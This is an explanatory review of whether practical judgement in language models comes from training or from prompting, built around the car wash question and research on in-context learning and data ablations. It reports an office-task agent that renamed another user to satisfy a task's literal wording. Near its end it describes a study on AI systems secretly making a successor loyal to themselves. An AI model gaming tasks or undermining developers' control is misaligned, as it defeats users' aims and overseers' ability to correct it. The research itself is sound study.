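# Common sense in language models: learned in training or drawn out by the prompt?

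## The question, the terms and the answers people give

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text in reply to text. People ask them for practical advice, and much of the advice is sound. But a model can miss something that most adults would notice, then get it right when someone rewords the question. Researchers interpret this pattern differently. Some think a model gains good judgement in training, when it learns from an enormous body of writing, and that the wording of a question draws that judgement out. Others give much of the credit to the person who words the question, and still others doubt that models have any judgement.

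The usual example is a question about a car wash. In February 2026 a Mastodon user, Kévin (@knowmadd), put it to four chat assistants. His message began "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away" and ended "Should I walk or drive?" All four said to walk. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash to be washed there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) names the four assistants as Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral.

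Opper AI, a company that gives developers access to many makers' models, then ran a larger test. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) gave the question to 53 models without further instructions and asked each to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 11 chose drive. Over ten more runs per model, only five chose drive every time (xAI's Grok-4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models), 33 never did, and 15 gave mixed answers. Of 10,000 people given the same choice, 71.5% correctly chose drive, a lower rate than seven of the models. In Opper's later poll of 35 models, *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 said walk and 12 said drive. The 53-model results date from that winter, and stronger models have come out since.

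Most of the wrong answers gave the same reasons, that 50 meters is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Perplexity's Sonar got the question right on the first run, but its argument was that walking burns calories, that calories come from food, and that producing food pollutes more than a very short drive. In the ten later runs it gave much the same argument and concluded "walk" each time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also chose "walk", even though its answer mentioned that one might need to drive the car into the wash anyway. Nearly every dispute about common sense in these systems involves one of the two cases shown here, a right answer without the relevant thought or a wrong answer despite it.

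Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Model Says Walk* that this small puzzle is useful because it is easy. It requires no specialist knowledge. The short distance is a prominent cue that suggests one answer, but the car has to be there, which rules that answer out. The need for the car is a hidden constraint, meaning an unstated fact that rules out the answer a question seems to invite. Hidden constraints are common in ordinary advice. A nearby pharmacy may be unable to fill the prescription, or a cheap copy shop may have no authority to certify a document.

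### Training, prompts and elicitation

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers inside it that determine what it computes. Training sets them. A prompt leaves them unchanged.

Training comes in two broad stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. As *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes, the correct answer at each point is simply the token (a word or a piece of one) that came next in the original. No one explicitly teaches the model about car washes, so if its weights come to hold the fact that a car must be present to be washed, it is because that fact helps to predict what people write. This stage produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant through further training on instructions,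 on people's preferences between answers, or on tasks that earn a reward. The popular question of whether common sense comes "from the data" therefore doesn't distinguish between two bodies of data that differ greatly in size and purpose.

The prompt is all the text that a model receives before it answers. In Wunderlich's test, that was little more than the question. In a commercial product, it usually includes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that a developer or operator places before the user's message and that the user may never see. If two people type the same words into two products, the products may therefore give the model quite different prompts, even if the weights are identical.

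Elicitation means getting a model to use knowledge or skill that its weights already hold. Suppose a model answers "walk", but answers "drive" when the prompt includes the line "first write down what has to be at the destination". One could say that the line elicited knowledge, or that whoever wrote it had spotted the catch and gave the model half the solution. Both descriptions fit the same change in the answer, which is why the dispute has lasted.

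### Common sense before language models

Common sense here means practical judgement: using unstated everyday knowledge to choose a sensible answer or action. The problem of giving machines common sense is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. Marcus and Davis (2025), in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, trace it to John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and in 1959 was the first to identify reasoning about the obvious as what makes the field hard. McCarthy proposed a program, the advice taker, whose users would improve its behaviour simply by telling it about its surroundings and what they wanted. By his definition, a program has common sense if it works out for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows.

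That definition has two inputs, which correspond fairly well to the prompt and the weights. It places common sense in the step that combines them, rather than in either input. In the car wash example, this is the step from "the car wash is 50 meters away" and a stored fact about car washes to the answer "drive".

McCarthy and his colleagues expected to write the stored facts in logic, but soon ran into the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. In *The Frame Problem Today* (1986), McCarthy summed it up as the problem of not having to state everything that an action leaves unchanged. Moving a block does not change its colour or the colour of any other block, and painting a block does not move it. A person never thinks to say so, but a purely logical program needs some basis for concluding it, and the number of such non-effects grows with every new object and action.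 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* treats this technical version as largely solved. There remains the broader question of how any reasoner picks out, from everything it knows, the few facts relevant to the case at hand. Jo places the car wash question under this broader problem, because the message never mentions where the car is, yet a human reader assumes that it is at home and sees that this matters.

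Another line of work tried to test for common sense. Its template was a sentence from Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" refers to the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" refers to the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader needs some idea of how councils and protesters behave to tell who is meant. In 2011, Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern made a benchmark of such pairs, the Winograd Schema Challenge, hoping that a program could not pass it using word statistics alone.

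By 2023 language models scored well on this test and similar ones, at least in aggregate. *Dialectical language model evaluation* (2023) acknowledges this but doubts how much the scores mean. Davis had reviewed the available benchmarks and found that many included encyclopedic facts and even expert knowledge, which a model can learn from a wide range of text. In *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, Do, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this complaint. They drew a single definition from the many in the literature, used it to sort the items of two datasets, and found that a large portion did not concern commonsense knowledge. Models did worse on the items that did, so an overall score on such a dataset will overstate the common sense of a model whose strength is general knowledge.

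### Why the answer is not a percentage

Trying to divide a model's judgement into a share from training and a share from the prompt leads to a problem, which the following invented figures illustrate. Suppose an old model and a new one each answer a set of questions like the car wash question, once with a plain prompt and once with a structured prompt that makes the model state the goal before it answers.

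| Invented example: share of answers correct | Plain prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 15% |
| New model | 20% | 95% |

The score rises by 85 points from the top left cell to the bottom right one, and the share credited to the prompt depends on which change is counted first. If the prompt changes first, the score goes from 10 to 15 and then, with the new model, to 95, so the prompt adds 5 points and the model adds 80. If the model changes first, the score goes from 10 to 20 and then to 95, so the model adds 10 points and the prompt adds 75. Both calculations are correct. They differ because 70 of the 85 points (95 − 20 − 15 + 10) appear only when the new model and the structured prompt are combined, and those 70 points are counted toward whichever change comes second.

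Averaging the two orders gives the prompt 40 points and the model 45, but this split is only a convention, since no single change in the table produces a gain of 40 or 45 points. A split would be meaningful if the structured prompt added the same 5 points to both models, in which case the new model would score 25% with it. The more a prompt's effect depends on the model, the less meaningful it is to credit each with a percentage of the gain.

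The zero point is also a problem. Removing either the training or the prompt removes the whole score, because a model with random weights gets nothing right under any prompt, and a fully trained model with no prompt has no question to answer. Even the "plain" column depends on a choice of wording, since a bare question is still a prompt, and another equally plain one might have scored differently.

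Two narrower questions can be answered: what changes when only the prompt varies, and what changes when only the training varies. Anyone with access to a model can run experiments on the first. Jo changed only the system prompt, and one model went from never answering the car wash question correctly to always doing so. The effect of training is harder to isolate. Wunderlich gave 53 models the same prompt, but they differ in size, design, post-training and default settings as well as in training data, so the spread in their scores can't be attributed to data. A proper test needs models that differ only in one stage or one portion of their training.

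### Four positions

One current answer is that pretraining supplies the judgement and the prompt only locates it. Reynolds and McDonell developed this view around GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The title referred to GPT-3's better performance on a task after a few worked examples in the prompt. This is a case of in-context learning, in which examples or instructions in the prompt change how a model does a task without changing its weights. Reynolds and McDonell thought that "learning" was often the wrong word. A few sentence pairs are not enough to learn French from, so if GPT-3 translates French after reading them, its vocabulary and grammar must come from the weights. The pairs only indicate which of its many learned tasks to carry out, which Reynolds and McDonell called task location.

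To test the idea, they removed the examples. A prompt with only the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon, scored 33.3 on a standard measure of overlap with human translations. Ten worked examples in the original paper's format scored 27.9. Adding one worked example to the bare prompt lowered its score to 27.6. Judging by the outputs, GPT-3 seemed to treat the example as the start of a story to continue. These results are for one task and the larger of two models. On the smaller model, the ten-example prompt scored slightly higher than the bare one. The web also has many examples of translation. But they argue more generally that a model has to capture a good deal about the world to predict what people write about it, and that a good prompt is one whose natural continuation is the desired answer. Other researchers later proposed a related idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis,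 which holds that post-training mainly teaches a model which of its existing abilities to display and in what style.

If this is right, prompts that contain no information about the problem should recover most of the performance that a badly worded prompt loses, and worked examples should help even when the model learns nothing from their content. No prompt should be able to produce judgement in an area that the training never covered.

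Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, credits the person typing for the right answers in the same exchanges. He compares the model to Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The horse was responding to small movements its questioners unintentionally made as the taps reached the right number. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, argues that people who prompt a model again and again cue it in the same way. They know the answer and push back until the model, which has only been guessing, gives it. Credit for the result then "falls squarely on the human in the loop". In the version in Communications of the ACM, he explicitly makes this criticism of chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out reasoning before its answer.

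In the car wash example, someone who is told to walk and asks how the car will get washed that way has already solved the problem. Jo, who used such a follow-up, concedes that it is leading. Kambhampati would ask whether a prompt adds knowledge about the problem or only tells the model to try again, and who confirms that the final answer is correct. Evidence for this view comes from planning puzzles. GPT-4 solved about 30% of problems in Blocks World, a standard test that involves stacking blocks to match a pattern. When Kambhampati's group disguised the names of the objects and actions, its performance collapsed, though ordinary planning software can handle such changes easily. Kambhampati concluded that the model had been retrieving plans that resembled the problem.

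Those results concern models from 2023, and part of the wider argument is now out of date. According to PPC Land's *Large language models lack true reasoning capabilities researchers argue*, Kambhampati held in April 2025 that neither language models nor the newer reasoning models could get beyond what humanity already knows, as true discoveries require. AI systems then produced new mathematics in 2026. The point about credit still holds, because it concerns how to read an experiment, whatever the model's ability. It implies that a prompt should help to the extent that its author knew the solution, and should help less when a program writes the follow-ups or when someone reuses the prompt on problems it was not written for.

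Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, one of the three people who devised the Winograd challenge, deny that language models have much common sense to elicit. In their view, the hope that it would "emerge" from enough text has failed repeatedly. In 2020 they tested GPT-3 and credited it with only "a tunnel-vision understanding of how words relate to one another". Later models stopped making GPT-3's particular mistakes but made others. In Davis's experiments, an OpenAI model from 2024 had an astronaut on the far side of the moon looking at the earth, and confused a pendulum's upswing with its downswing. Marcus and Davis write that "any one example can be fixed, but examples keep rolling in." They allow that models may have "knowledge of some form", but they think the models lack reasoning about things that have properties, exist in space and last through time, and they doubt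 that more text will supply it.

They also cite a test of AI agents on simulated office work, in which one agent couldn't find the colleague it needed on the company's chat system, so it renamed another user to match. This satisfied the literal wording of the task but defeated its purpose. On this view, the model got the car wash question wrong because it matched it to a familiar type of question about short distances, and a model that now gets it right may simply have seen the example. If so, that model should still fail on a new question with the same structure but a different setting, and irrelevant details should continue to affect its answers. A prompt could help only by stating the missing fact or by making the question look like one the model already gets right. The essay's examples come from models of 2024 and earlier, so the strength of its case now depends on whether newer models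 keep producing new failures of the same kind.

Several papers from 2026 take a position between these, that the knowledge is in the weights but the model applies it unreliably. *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of brainteasers, attributes failures like the car wash to the model not activating knowledge it has. It adds that the model also learned the habit that gets in the way, "near means walk", from millions of examples, and that the habit was right in most of them. Training would then be the source of both the fact and the habit that overrides it, which complicates giving the data simple credit. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, call the failure "a routing problem, not a knowledge problem", partly because a simple classifier could predict from the internal activity of two models whether the constraint applied.

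In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) describe a failure of "elicitation, not competence". They wrote 1,145 questions that each bury an impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, under numbers and procedure, and gave them to 12 models. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, but this rate is a poor guide to everyday use because they kept questions that had already fooled a strong model. When they asked again about the relevant fact without the misleading task, the models could often supply it. However, they retested cases in which the model had noticed the impossibility the first time and gone along with the request anyway. The result is weaker evidence about cases where a model never raised the problem, which made up 29% to 60% of answers, depending on the model.

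If stored knowledge is going unused, a model that says to walk to the car wash should still answer correctly when asked directly whether a car has to be present to be washed. Signs of the constraint should be detectable inside the model while it gets the answer wrong. A reminder should also correct the answer without causing errors on questions where the constraint is absent, such as whether to walk to the same car wash to buy a gift card. People who hold this view disagree about whether prompting works. Wu and colleagues report that light prompting closes much of the gap. Li and colleagues say that prompting cannot repair the fault, because the prompts they tried mostly made models more cautious in general.

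A correct reply to the direct question about the car would be compatible with all these views. Reynolds and McDonell would predict it, and so would Kambhampati, who calls models a rich source of approximate knowledge and doubts only their ability to assemble it into a plan that works. Marcus and Davis can accept it too, since a model can recite a fact without reasoning with it. Varying the content of the prompt does more to separate the views. If an instruction to state the goal first, written by someone who has never heard of the car wash question, changed a model's answer to "drive" and kept working on unfamiliar problems, that would count against Kambhampati's account and against the claim that models only match surface patterns. If only prompts that mention the car worked, it would be much harder to argue that they merely locate something the model had already learned.

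## Theory: what a prompt can change in a trained model

A theory of prompting has to explain how the same weights can produce "walk" after one wording and "drive" after another. According to one influential theory, the model uses the prompt as evidence about the kind of text it is continuing. Pretraining gives the model practice at this. For example, a page that opens with a name and a date of birth is probably a biography, and a model that picks up on this will predict the rest of the page better.

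### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) formalized this idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Bayesian inference is the standard rule for revising probabilities as evidence comes in. Xie and colleagues assume that each training document has a hidden "concept" that determines what tends to follow what. In Wikipedia biographies, for instance, a nationality tends to follow a name. Suppose a prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". Biographies aren't written this way, but the shared pattern still points to the biography concept, which makes "Polish" a likely next word.

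The model's prediction is an average over all the concepts:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The first factor is the probability of an output if a given concept is the right one. The second is the weight on that concept given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to the concept's prior (its probability before the prompt, which pretraining sets) multiplied by the probability of the prompt under that concept. If there are only a few concepts, the integral is a sum.

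Each further example multiplies the weights again, so the weight on a wrong concept tends to shrink exponentially. But prompts join examples in ways that ordinary text doesn't. "German" rarely comes just before "Mahatma Gandhi" in real writing, and every such join adds some noise. Xie and colleagues prove that predictions become optimal as examples accumulate if the information inside each example outweighs this noise. The proof also assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text exactly and that the right concept is in that text.

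They then trained small models on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept, and when the prompts came from five concepts that the training text lacked. In some settings the models did better with no examples than with a few, perhaps because the format of the examples was distracting. GPT-3's lower translation score after one worked example may have a similar explanation.

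### The car wash question in numbers

The same arithmetic applies to the car wash question if "concept" means a way of reading the question. This invented example has two readings. Under the short-trip reading, the question is about how to travel a short distance, and the model answers "drive" 5% of the time. Under the errand reading, it is about a task that needs the car, and the model answers "drive" 98% of the time. If pretraining gives the short-trip reading a prior of 0.9 and the errand reading 0.1, the chance of "drive" is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.98, or about 14%.

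If the prompt also states the goal, such as "I want to end up with a clean car", and this statement is 20 times more likely to appear under the errand reading, the weights change from 0.9 and 0.1 to a ratio of 0.9 to 2. Rescaled to sum to 1, they are 0.31 and 0.69, so the chance of "drive" rises to about 69%.

| Invented example | Short-trip reading | Errand reading | Chance of "drive" |
|---|---|---|---|
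| Question alone | 0.90 | 0.10 | 14% |
| With the goal statement | 0.31 | 0.69 | 69% |
| With a second, independent cue of equal strength | 0.02 | 0.98 | 96% |

The goal statement never mentions that the car has to be at the car wash. That knowledge comes from the weights, and it is reflected in the model answering "drive" 98% of the time under the errand reading. If that rate were only 30%, the same goal statement would bring the overall rate of "drive" answers to just 22%. A prompt can therefore fail because it doesn't shift the model to the right reading, or because the model lacks good judgement under that reading.

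The effect also depends heavily on the prior, so the same sentence can seem very effective on one model and useless on another. With equal priors, the goal statement raises the probability of "drive" from about 52% to 94%. With a prior of 0.001 on the errand reading, it raises that probability only from 5% to 7%.

If the errand reading has a prior of zero, no prompt can help, because zero multiplied by any number is zero. This would be the strict form of the claim that a prompt can't produce judgement in an area that training never covered. This form is hard to apply in practice, since nobody has a list of a real model's readings and their priors. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, also describes research in which transformers (the type of network behind most language models) behaved like Bayesian predictors and still handled classes of mathematical function absent from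 their training.

This account can explain any changed answer after the fact, by saying that the new wording raised the weight of some hidden reading. It is testable only if it predicts something in advance, for example that two independent cues will combine as they do in the table.

### Tasks that a prompt cannot reach

Prompting can fail even when the prior is not zero, as Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) showed with coin flips in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They start from the result that a network trained to minimize prediction error over a mixture of tasks approaches the ideal Bayesian predictor for that mixture. For any single task in the mixture, some prompt of ordinary tokens will make this predictor nearly optimal, though the prompt may have to be long. But there may be no such prompt when the target is itself a mixture of tasks,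 even if training covered all of them.

The experiment used small networks trained on sequences of 100 coin flips. Each sequence came from a coin with a random bias, with all biases equally likely. The next step was to adapt the networks to a single coin with a bias of 0.2. None of the 64 possible prefixes of six flips was enough for optimal predictions, but a soft prompt of the same length was. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) fed into the model in place of words. The vectors need not match any word, so nobody could type them.

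The second target was a pair of coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and each sequence was equally likely to come from either. No kind of prefix achieved this target, even when the soft prompt was lengthened to 25 vectors, but retraining all the weights did. Given the training mixture, any run of flips makes one region of biases look most likely. An even split of heads and tails suggests a fair coin, for example, and no run can rule out every bias except 0.2 and 0.8.

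Genewein and colleagues are cautious about extending this to large language models, which are trained imperfectly and on limited data. They add that it is hard to say what counts as a new task for such a model. A coin with a bias that never came up in training isn't a new task, because the network has learned to handle biases in general. By the same reasoning, a question about walking to a car wash may not be a new task for a model whose training data never mentioned such a trip but included many other errands that require bringing something along.

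### Recognising a task and learning one

In the Bayesian account, worked examples help a model identify a task it already knows. The model may also learn something new from them. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calls these task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model uses the examples to identify the kinds of inputs and answers involved, then relies on what it learned in pretraining. In task learning, it picks up a new rule from how the inputs are paired with answers.

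Putting wrong answers in the examples is one way to test whether a model learns a task from them or only uses them to identify a task it can already do. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues gave models examples with random labels, so that "The movie is great" might be labeled "negative". Performance hardly dropped. The examples seemed to identify the task as judging sentiment, which the models could already do. This fits Reynolds and McDonell's idea of task location.

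Pan and colleagues noted that most of those experiments used 16 examples and models with at most 13 billion weights. They extended the comparison to 16 classification datasets and three families of models, GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, with up to 175 billion weights. They tested prompts with correct labels, prompts with random labels, and prompts that had no instructions and used arbitrary symbols, such as numbers, in place of the labels. With the third kind, the model could succeed only by learning from the examples which symbol stood for which label.

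With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by around 10 points after eight examples, but larger models and more examples brought little improvement. With arbitrary symbols, small models did poorly, while large ones improved steadily with more examples. At 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary symbols as with correct, meaningful labels. The gains were smaller on the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

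In a related 2023 test, Jerry Wei and colleagues flipped the labels so that every positive review counted as negative. Small models mostly kept to the usual meaning of the labels, while large ones could follow the flipped labels. Wei's group also found that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, strengthened a model's reliance on the usual meanings more than its ability to learn new pairings.

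These results are evidence that some models can learn from a prompt. The smaller models did not seem to, but the larger ones could pick up an arbitrary rule from a few dozen lines. Pan and colleagues concede that this might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model matches the examples to a more abstract pattern from pretraining. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, later found that recognition and learning compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition went with worse in-context learning.

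The label experiments used only classification tasks and models from 2023 or earlier. Learning from a prompt to label positive reviews "7" is also much simpler than learning from one when an errand needs a car. For practical judgement, the experiments mainly show that a good result with worked examples is ambiguous. The examples may have taught the model to look for hidden constraints, or they may only have signalled that the questions had a catch.

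### Limits that come from the network itself

Other research starts from the transformer's attention layers, which let each token draw on the others through a weighted average whose weights (here called attention) add up to 100%. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, asked how a prefix placed before the text changes this average. They studied prefix-tuning, which inserts trained vectors at every layer. Prefix-tuning can do anything that an ordinary prompt placed before the text can do, so its limits apply to such prompts as well.

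In a single attention layer, the prefix takes a share of the attention and scales down the rest in proportion. If the prefix receives a share *a*, then

new attention to a token = old attention × (1 − *a*)

Suppose a token gives 60% of its attention to "50 meters" and 30% to "wash". A prefix that takes half of the token's attention leaves 30% and 15%, so the distance still gets twice as much as the washing. Changing the model's weights could reverse that ratio. The prefix also adds to the layer's output, but always in the same direction, whatever the rest of the text is.

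Petrov's group demonstrated the consequences on small transformers. They trained one to sort digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Retraining all its weights for descending order gave 85% accuracy on that task, but tuning a prefix while keeping the original weights gave 0%. A second model was trained on four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two) with no signal indicating which to perform, and it did each about a quarter of the time. A tuned prefix could make it perform any one of the four with at least 90% accuracy. In a larger model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix achieved 93% accuracy on a combination absent from training, sorting up and then adding one, but only 1% on a task that required counting repeated digits.

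Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts can bring out or combine skills from pretraining but cannot teach completely new ones. The strict result about attention holds for one layer. In a deeper network, a prefix at one layer changes the next layer's input and so can change its attention, though in a more restricted way than retraining can. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly altered attention patterns in large language models but still performed badly, and concludes that fixed attention is not the cause. The explanation for the sorting results may therefore not carry over to large models, though the results themselves stand. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) separately proves a related limit, that no soft prompt can make a suitable single-layer transformer reproduce certain small datasets.

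Soft prompts and tuned prefixes are more flexible than prompts made of real tokens, which Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. They proved that deciding whether any prompt of reasonable length will make a given transformer do a given task is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. So if a researcher tries ten prompts and none of them works, an eleventh still might, and the failure is weak evidence that the weights lack the knowledge.

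They also showed that when a prompt is much shorter than the answer, its influence fades over the later parts of the answer. A much longer prompt can outweigh the question, so that the model gives nearly the same answer to any two questions of equal length that end in the same token. Such a model could not distinguish a trip to have the car washed from a trip to buy a gift card. But the theorem applies only beyond some length that depends on the model, and only if the answer is longer than the question, so it doesn't cover a one-word answer such as "drive".

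Their last result concerns prompts tuned on a set of examples. For good performance to carry over reliably to new cases, the number of examples has to grow in proportion to the length of the prompt. The guarantee is very conservative. By their formula, a 100-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need nearly 890,000 examples to keep the gap between performance on the examples and on new cases within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. The number is so large because the guarantee covers every possible prompt of that length at once, including ones that fit the examples by luck. A person who writes a prompt from general principles, rather than searching for one that fits the examples, is in a better position than this worst case.

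### Proofs that prompting can do anything

Some theorems appear to contradict this. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that a single transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. In their construction, the prompt contains a program in a simple language with instructions such as "move left" and "write 1", and the transformer's weights act as an interpreter for that language. The transformer runs the program one step at a time and writes each step down as chain-of-thought so that it can read back its progress later.

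Qiu and colleagues prove that such a transformer exists, but not that training on human text produces one. Because they choose the weights so that prompts will work, their result doesn't show what a prompt can do with the weights that training produces. Petrov and colleagues and Genewein and colleagues study that question.

Yu and colleagues give the same reason why their limits don't contradict the theorem. The definitions of the transformer also differ. Qiu's transformer uses an idealized attention that can pick out exactly one token from a text of any length, and it calculates without rounding. Yu's version spreads its attention over the whole text, as real models do, so a short question counts for less and less as the prompt grows.

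*On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a review, describes a proof that a prefix can make a frozen transformer approximate any continuous function. Hsu and Lai (2026) point out in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that earlier proofs of this kind relied on particular weights that training might never produce. They showed that the right soft prompt can make even a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions.

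Training seems hardly to matter here because the prompt supplies almost all the information about the function. Each vector in the prompt encodes the function's value at one sample point, and the network estimates the value elsewhere by averaging over nearby samples. A closer approximation needs a longer prompt. Petrov and colleagues had made a similar point about their own constructions, in which one trained vector serves as a table of all the answers. They note that someone who already had such a table would not need a learning algorithm.

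In Qiu's theorem, too, the prompt contains the solution. Someone could make that transformer answer "drive", but only by writing a program into the prompt that works out when an errand needs a car. Kambhampati would rightly credit the programmer. The universality proofs therefore don't support the idea that good judgement is already in the weights and needs only the right prompt to bring it out.

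### Text that the model writes for itself

The Bayesian calculation above treats the prompt as finished before the model answers, but a model often writes several sentences before giving its answer, and each becomes part of the text it uses to choose the next word. In the car wash example, suppose the model opens by remarking that the car has to be there, and that this remark is 20 times more likely under the errand reading (80% against 4%). After writing it, the model's chance of answering "drive" is 69%, the same as if the user had supplied the cue.

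An ideal Bayesian predictor, however, gains nothing from this on average, because it cannot learn anything about the user's question from sentences it made up itself. The model would write the remark only 11.6% of the time. In the other 88.4% of cases, the remark's absence would count slightly against the errand reading, and the chance of "drive" would fall to about 7%. The average across both cases is 14%, the same as at the start.

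Real models may not follow this rule. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property, a version of the same requirement for data whose order doesn't matter, and that their in-context learning is therefore not truly Bayesian. Writing before it answers also lets a model do more computation. Qiu and colleagues note that a transformer that must answer immediately cannot determine whether a string of arbitrary length has an odd or even number of 1s, but one that writes out intermediate steps can. If a model answers "walk" immediately but "drive" after writing a few sentences, the prompt may only have given it time to combine two facts it already had.

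## Studies that change or trace the training data

In the Bayesian account, pretraining sets a model's prior over ways of reading a question. The most direct way to find out which text leads a model to a given judgement is to train two models on data that differ only in that text and compare their answers. Each comparison means training a model from scratch or at least repeating a late stage of training, which takes a lot of compute, so most of the models are small. A method that needs less compute starts with a trained model and traces an answer back to the text that may have produced it.

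### Retraining on different text

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) presents SynPro, a method for getting more out of a limited supply of human writing. A small language model rewrites each document in two ways. Rephrasing changes the wording but keeps the content, while reformatting turns the document into something like a question with its answer, a comparison or a line of reasoning. The rewriting model is rewarded for good prose, faithfulness to the source, and text that the model being pretrained has not yet learned.

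They then ran ablations, removing one part of the method at a time and retraining. The models had 400 million weights and were trained on 0.8 billion tokens of original text plus the rewrites. Yu and Xiong report that commonsense accuracy fell by 2.6 points without reformatting and by 3.7 points without the reward for good prose. The scores they list for four commonsense tests average to slightly smaller drops, of about 2.2 and 3.0 points. Most of the loss came from CommonsenseQA, on which the full method scored 38.8% and the two reduced versions scored 34.2% and 32.0%.

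Reformatting should add no new facts, so these drops suggest that how well a model learns everyday knowledge depends partly on the form of its training text. A larger comparison supports this. A model with 2 billion weights, trained on 4 billion tokens of original text and the reformatted versions, scored 47.3% on CommonsenseQA, while a model of the same size trained on about 70 billion tokens of unrepeated original text scored 41.7%. The model that did the reformatting may have introduced some knowledge, although an automatic checker judged 96.1% of the reformatted samples faithful.

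On CommonsenseQA, where guessing among the five options scores 20%, even the best 400M model got most questions wrong. On OpenBookQA, another of the four tests, the 2.2-point loss without reformatting amounts to only 11 questions out of 500. Yu and Xiong list one score per version, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary if they trained the same version twice. The ablations are reasonable evidence about how a small model first learns everyday knowledge, but a far larger model may already have been trained on most everyday facts in many forms and might gain nothing from the same change. The tests also consist of short multiple-choice questions, which need not involve a hidden constraint.

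A model may know two facts and still fail to combine them. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this using an artificial world of 64 entities and 8 relations. Each of the world's 512 facts specifies which entity a relation leads to from a given entity. Some training examples, called atomic, ask for a single step. Others ask for every step of a chain, in which the result of one step is the starting point for the next. Every fact appears in atomic examples, but Huang and colleagues excluded some facts (30% in one setting) from all the training chains. They tested whether the model could use those facts in a chain.

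A model in this position is like one that has read that cars get washed at car washes but has never seen anyone plan a trip around that fact. Training on a mixture of atomic examples and chains worked better than training on either alone. Longer chains required a larger share of atomic examples, which Huang and colleagues found surprising. They attribute this to long chains using up a fixed training budget, which leaves less of it for facts that no chain contains. The share also generally had to rise as the chains covered more of the facts.

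The network had one layer, and its world lacked the vagueness of ordinary life. Huang and colleagues report that the difficulty and coverage of the reasoning data also mattered in tests with natural-language questions and mathematical text. They cite an earlier finding by Akter and others that reasoning examples in pretraining bring benefits that the same examples can't fully provide after pretraining. If this holds for everyday matters, a model could answer "walk" to the car wash question even if its training corpus contained every fact needed, because too little of the text uses those facts in reasoning.

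### Text about AI and a model's later choices

The largest controlled experiment of this kind, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), tested whether training a model on text about misbehaving AI systems makes it more likely to choose as they do. It compared models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a stage called midtraining, on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. One model was trained on the ordinary mix. For another, a blocklist removed documents about AI, which made up about 9% of the pretraining text. Two more were trained on the ordinary mix plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision. The system behaves well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

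The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, an AI system is designing its successor and could secretly make the successor loyal to the current system's values rather than to the developers' goals. Tice and colleagues had generated synthetic documents about similar situations for 2,671 of the questions, with an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents.

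| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

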